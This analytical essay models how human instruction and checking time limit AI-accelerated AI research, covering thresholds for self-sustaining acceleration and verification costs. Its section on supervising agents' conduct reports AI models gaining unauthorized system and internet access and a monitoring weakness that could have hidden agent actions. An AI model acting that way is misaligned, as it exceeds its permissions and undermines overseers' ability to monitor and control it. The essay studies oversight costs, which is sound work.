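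Changing how a model converts AI work into research progress can move its forecast by years. In December 2025, AI Futures Project moved its forecast for full coding automation about three to five years later, largely because it now expected less acceleration from AI before that point. In the comparison it used to explain the change, the reduced acceleration accounted for about two of five years. Adding compute for experiments as a second input, where the earlier model had only labor, accounted for about one more year. The project did not test the effect of a limit on human checking, but a delay of about a year from one missing input suggests that such a limit could matter.

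### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For acceleration to sustain itself, a product of three numbers has to exceed 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

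They set the first number to about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third number is about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. The second number therefore has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, compounded. This figure comes from spreading the fourfold productivity gain that engineers reported from using Claude in an Anthropic survey over the 16 points between the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

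Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. They add that research effort rises by less than people's productivity does, because research also needs other inputs. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If labor had the same weight in research effort, a fourfold gain in labor would raise research effort 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

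To sustain itself, the feedback would have to be about 1.8 times as strong at 9% per point, or about five times as strong at 3%. Naam estimates the shortfall at roughly 5 to 10 times in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*. The match between the 3% case and the lower end of his range may be a coincidence, but it shows how much the result depends on converting a gain in labor into a gain in research.

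The estimate is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point is rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

The paper also gives a formula for AI labor itself:

effective AI labor = C^γ × K

K is the amount of compute that runs the agents, C is their capability, and γ measures how much capability adds compared with running more agents. A constant discount for failures would not change the threshold. If failures always removed 30% of AI labor, a 1% increase in capability would still increase the remaining labor by the same percentage as without failures. A discount changes the threshold only if it shrinks as models improve, or if human attention caps output. If output is the harmonic mean of AI and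 human labor, and there is 100 times as much AI labor as human labor, 10% more AI labor raises output by only about 0.1%.

Cunningham and colleagues discuss this cap qualitatively. They say a shortage of human labor could reduce the value of additional compute for agents, and they expect AI to speed up work that is easy to verify more than work that is hard to verify. Neither effect has its own number in the calibration.

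Their second method of estimating the gain per point accounts for the discounts indirectly. It multiplies γ, which they put at 0.15 to 0.3, by the share of research spending that goes to running agents. A laboratory that gets little from additional agents should spend less on them, which lowers the share. For the estimate to reach 15%, agents would have to account for at least half of all research spending. The companies do not publish that share. It also reflects only what a laboratory believes agents contribute, so if many of the agents' errors go undetected, the laboratory will spend too much on agents and the method will overstate their contribution.

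### Counting the discounts twice

A measured gain in productivity already includes the discounts. Anthropic's engineers had spent time on failed attempts, instructions and checks before they estimated their gain, so multiplying the fourfold gain by a success rate of 0.7 would subtract the failures a second time. An estimate that starts from a count of agents needs all the discounts, because the count doesn't reflect any of that lost time.

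In the invented laboratory, output rises from 100 to 309 researcher-days, or to about 3.1 times its original level. Subtracting failures a second time would lower that figure to 2.2 times, while adding the agents to the staff at face value would raise it to 41 times.

Many figures contain some of the discounts but not others.

| Figure | Failed attempts | Human time for instruction and checking | Undetected errors |
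|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents a stock of chips can run | No | No | No |
| METR's time horizons | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's rates of unaided success | Yes | No | No |
| Merged code per engineer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Researchers' estimates of their own productivity | Yes | Yes | Only errors they have since found |
| Speed at which a company's models improve | Yes | Yes | Yes, once they affect the models |

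OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without, each person produces about 1.7 times as much with agents. That is far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, although the companies asked different questions. Answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, but these researchers knew how often their agents fail and how much time the agents take.

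The broadest measurement so far comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This speed-up already reflects the company's losses from failed runs, slow reviews and false results. METR attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that share, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

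Counting agents alone would have suggested a much larger change. If Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents ran nonstop, they would work as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees, about 12 times the staff that Epoch estimated for all leading AI companies combined in 2025. The discounts explain only part of the difference between that figure and a doubling, because progress also depends on compute for experiments and on how quickly good ideas run out.

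A measured gain holds only under the conditions of the measurement. If the invented laboratory doubled its number of agents, its output would still be 3.1 times the original, but an analyst who assumed that the gain would double too would predict 6.2 times. METR's result could mislead in the same way if Anthropic's researchers were about to run out of time. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

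## Whether the discounts shrink as AI systems improve

In the invented laboratory, one hour of human attention yields 3.7 hours of correct research, before any losses from undetected errors. How far better AI systems can raise that figure depends on how much human time each hour of accepted work requires:

human time per hour of accepted work = (I + V) / (p × T)

I and V are the hours of instruction and checking per attempt, p is the success probability, and T is the length of the task in human-equivalent hours. The laboratory's value is 0.75 / (0.7 × 4) = 0.27. If this value falls toward zero as AI systems improve, a few people could eventually direct any amount of research. If it stops falling at, say, 0.05, one person can deliver at most 20 people's work, however capable the agents become.

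Higher success rates alone cannot bring the value below 0.19, because each four-hour task still takes 45 minutes of human time. To lower it further, the laboratory has to give agents longer tasks or spend less human time on each task.

### How checking time grows with task length

Longer tasks save checking time only if the time needed to check them grows more slowly than the tasks do. Suppose checking time grows as T^b, and a four-hour task takes half an hour to check:

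V = 0.5 × (T / 4)^b

The table gives the checking share for four values of b.

| Task length | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 16 hours | 3.1% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| 64 hours | 0.8% | 3.1% | 12.5% | 21.8% |
| 256 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 12.5% | 28.7% |

With b = 1, checking always takes an eighth of the time the work would take, so one person can never deliver more than eight people's work, even with agents that never fail and need no instructions. With b = 0.5, the limit is 32 people's work on 64-hour tasks and rises as tasks get longer. If task lengths doubled every four months, the pace Anthropic gives for benchmark tasks, the ratio of checking time to work time would halve every eight months.

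With b = 0.5, the laboratory could gain from longer tasks even if agents usually failed at them. An attempt at a 64-hour task would take 2.25 human hours, including 15 minutes of instruction. If agents succeeded more than 13% of the time, 64-hour tasks would need less human time per accepted hour than four-hour tasks. With b = 1, agents would have to succeed more than 48% of the time.

The value of b depends on the work. It is close to 0 if one test can show whether the work is correct, as when a program checks a formal proof. It is close to 1 if a reader has to follow every step. It can exceed 1 if the parts of a project affect one another, because doubling the number of parts creates about four times as many pairs to check.

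By Amdahl's law, the kind of work that is hardest to check can limit a whole project. Suppose the checking share falls to zero for nine tenths of the laboratory's work but stays at 50% for the rest, such as designing evaluations. The average checking share is then 5%, so one person can deliver at most the work of 20 people.

No AI company appears to have published checking times by task length, so b is unknown for AI research. The available evidence is indirect.

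### Signs that agents need less supervision

Anthropic tracks how often Claude Code sessions succeed, meaning that the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Success on routine tasks also rose, from 65% in September 2025 to 90% in May 2026, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, which summarizes the same data. Anthropic also reports that its staff corrected Claude or took over from it less and less often during the year.

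If each attempt takes 0.75 human hours and people retry until one succeeds, raising the success rate from 26% to 76% cuts the human time per completed task from 2.9 hours to one hour. Further improvement on the same tasks cannot save as much again, because even a 100% success rate would leave 0.75 hours per task.

The success rates may also be too high. A Claude model judged the sessions, and it may miss the same errors as the agent. A session without corrections could mean that the user overlooked a mistake, or no longer read the code closely enough to find one.

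One of Anthropic's examples gives a rough idea of how much human time supervision takes. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years, or about 8,000 hours, to do the same work. If the engineer spent the whole working month, about 170 hours, on supervision, that was about 2% of the time a person would have needed. The share was higher if colleagues also reviewed the fixes. However, this work was unusually easy to check because anyone could see whether the errors had stopped.

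People also spend time deciding what an agent should do next. To test whether models could take over some of these decisions, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher took an unproductive detour. It gave models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude model with access to the session's outcome judged whether the proposed step or the researcher's was better. Steps from Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51% of the time, and steps from its best model in April 2026 won 64%.

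Those moments favored the models because Anthropic had picked ones where the researcher's choice was poor. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At rates of 64% for poor choices and 20% for strong ones, a model would beat the researcher in more than half of all decisions only if over 68% of the researcher's decisions were poor.

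Nobody tried the models' suggestions, so the judge also had to imagine how they would have worked out. The test is therefore better evidence that models' judgment is improving than that it can replace a researcher's. For now, a laboratory could ask models for second opinions, but someone would still have to decide when to follow them.

### Why checking may stay expensive

The model by Catalini and colleagues gives the most detailed argument that people will remain the limit. Its two costs for a task are, in simplified form:

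cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time / expert's experience

Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating each task but doesn't change the cost of verifying the result. The share of tasks that agents can do cheaply therefore grows faster than the share that people can afford to check.

In the model, verification stays expensive for three main reasons. Some errors take months or years to appear. Experience reduces the cost of checking, but experts are scarce and may charge more than the time they save is worth. If an expert with twice the experience costs three times as much, verification becomes 50% more expensive. And when AI takes over the routine work that juniors learn from, fewer people become experts.

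Slow feedback uses up less human attention than the formula implies. Catalini and colleagues count the whole period in which an error could go unnoticed as part of the cost, even if checking takes little active work. But a researcher who waits three weeks for a large training run can spend most of that time on something else, so the wait delays the project without using three weeks of attention.

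Scarce expertise is a more convincing limit, because a laboratory cannot quickly train people to judge an unfamiliar kind of experiment. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. But that study covers the whole economy, while the leading AI companies have been hiring quickly. A shortage of trained juniors would also take years to become a shortage of experts, and AI systems may change a lot by then.

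AI might help train replacements. The paper suggests that practice with AI could compress years of experience into months, according to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), but this is not a measured result. Earlier experiments found that developers who used AI to learn a programming library understood it less well.

The model's most questionable assumption is that the cost to verify does not depend on computing power. AI already speeds up some checks, such as the assessment of bug warnings. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that better tools for observing agents could reduce the cost, but warn that AI reviewers may share the agents' blind spots.

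The model's definitions also build in part of the conclusion. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program can test the result, it counts as work that machines can do, so "verification" means only the checks that still need people. Those checks are expensive by definition, but the model does not establish how many will remain. It gives good reason to expect checking costs to fall more slowly than the costs of running agents, but it does not show that human time per hour of accepted work will stop falling at some floor.

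In *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research*, Briggs expects AI to automate most of the work of deciding whether a claim is coherent and whether its author tested it properly. He expects that finding out whether the result holds on new data will stay expensive, because someone has to collect the data. But Briggs is writing about social science. In machine learning, getting new data often means doing another training run, which uses computing power but little human attention.

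Better agents could also produce work that is harder to check. Chan and colleagues point out that automated research might use mathematics that people struggle to follow, and that faster progress would raise the stakes of individual decisions. But agents leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which would be unacceptable with human employees. These effects could raise or lower b.

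### Supervising agents' conduct

An agent can produce a correct result and still do something it was not allowed to do. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post by Anthropic, describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. A test of the final result would not reveal such behavior. Detecting it requires monitoring the agent's actions, and that work grows with the length of the run even when the work of checking the result does not.

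Laboratories lost working time to incidents like these in 2026. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the time of the report, but some environments still needed manual review or better monitoring tools. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training models with rewards for completing tasks) on its latest models for two weeks, according to the statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*.

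OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, this pause lasted 11 days and covered internal use of the company's most advanced models as well as their training. OpenAI's researchers could not have relied on agents running those models during the pause.

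By December 2026, OpenAI had been training its most advanced models again for two months, but Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. The company will wait 14 days before using newly trained models to research their successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

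A 14-day wait takes calendar time but little human attention, while moving staff to monitoring takes their attention away from other work. If ten of the invented laboratory's 100 researchers did nothing but monitor agents, the other 90 could handle 960 attempts a day instead of 1,067. Output before subtracting undetected errors would fall from 373 to 336 researcher-days.

Some of the work of supervising agents may be temporary. A laboratory has to build a secure training environment only once, and automatic monitors can read most of the logs. But Anthropic says that improving monitoring gets harder as models advance, and that its audits before release did not reveal how serious the problem was. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness at OpenAI that could have let agents keep hundreds of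 actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified this. Supervision could therefore take more work for a while, even as agents get better at research.

### Accepting more errors

Laboratories can also save human time by skipping checks. Catalini and colleagues argue that companies will have a reason to skip them, because they keep the gains from unchecked work while others bear part of the damage. Chan and colleagues note that an organization able to oversee its agents may still not do so, because of cost or negligence.

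The same incentive can exist inside a laboratory. The table compares a day's work by two researchers in the invented laboratory who each spend 15 minutes on every set of instructions. One checks every result and catches four fifths of the failures, while the other checks nothing. Each wrong result later wastes eight hours of research.

| One researcher's day | Checks everything | Checks nothing |
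|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10.7 | 32 |
| Accepted results | 8.1 | 32 |
| Wrong results accepted | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| Research after subtracting the damage | 24.7 hours | 12.8 hours |

The researcher who checks nothing appears four times as productive but contributes about half as much. If colleagues suffer most of the damage, that researcher may not notice.

If agents succeeded more than 74% of the time, the researcher in this example would contribute more by checking nothing. The threshold would rise to 97% if each wrong result wasted 80 hours. A laboratory with very reliable agents could therefore increase its output of useful research by no longer checking low-stakes work.

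It would still have to audit random samples of the results, but the number of audits would stay about the same even with ten times as many tasks of the same kind. For low-stakes work, the human time needed per hour of accepted work could therefore become very small without a dangerous rise in errors.

### Data that would distinguish the cases

Human time per hour of accepted work can fall because people stop checking, so a fall does not by itself show that the discounts are shrinking. Analysts would also need to know how the error rate changed.

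| What is happening | Human time per hour of accepted work | Errors later found in accepted work |
|---|---|---|
| Agents need less checking | Falls | Stay level or fall |
| Checking has reached a floor | Stops falling | Stay level |
| Laboratories skip needed checks | Falls | Rise |

Besides records of researchers' time, Chan and colleagues propose measuring how well past oversight worked and how often AI systems subvert controls. They think time records are one of the easier measurements for companies to start with, and reviews of past oversight are the most laborious.

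A large laboratory could perhaps spare the staff time for such a review. To tell an error rate of 10% from one of 20% with reasonable confidence, it would need to recheck about 200 randomly chosen results from each of two periods. At two hours each, the 400 rechecks would take 800 hours, or one day's work for the invented laboratory's 100 researchers. The recheck has to be more thorough than the original check, or it will miss the same errors.

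Estimating b takes less additional work. A laboratory would record how long each result took to check, estimate how long a person would have needed for the task, and fit a curve for each kind of work. The data should include failed attempts as well as successful ones. METR already asked the maintainers in its code-review study for both times, so publishing those figures could give a first estimate of b for short software tasks. Finding out whether b stays the same for research that takes weeks would require records from the laboratories.
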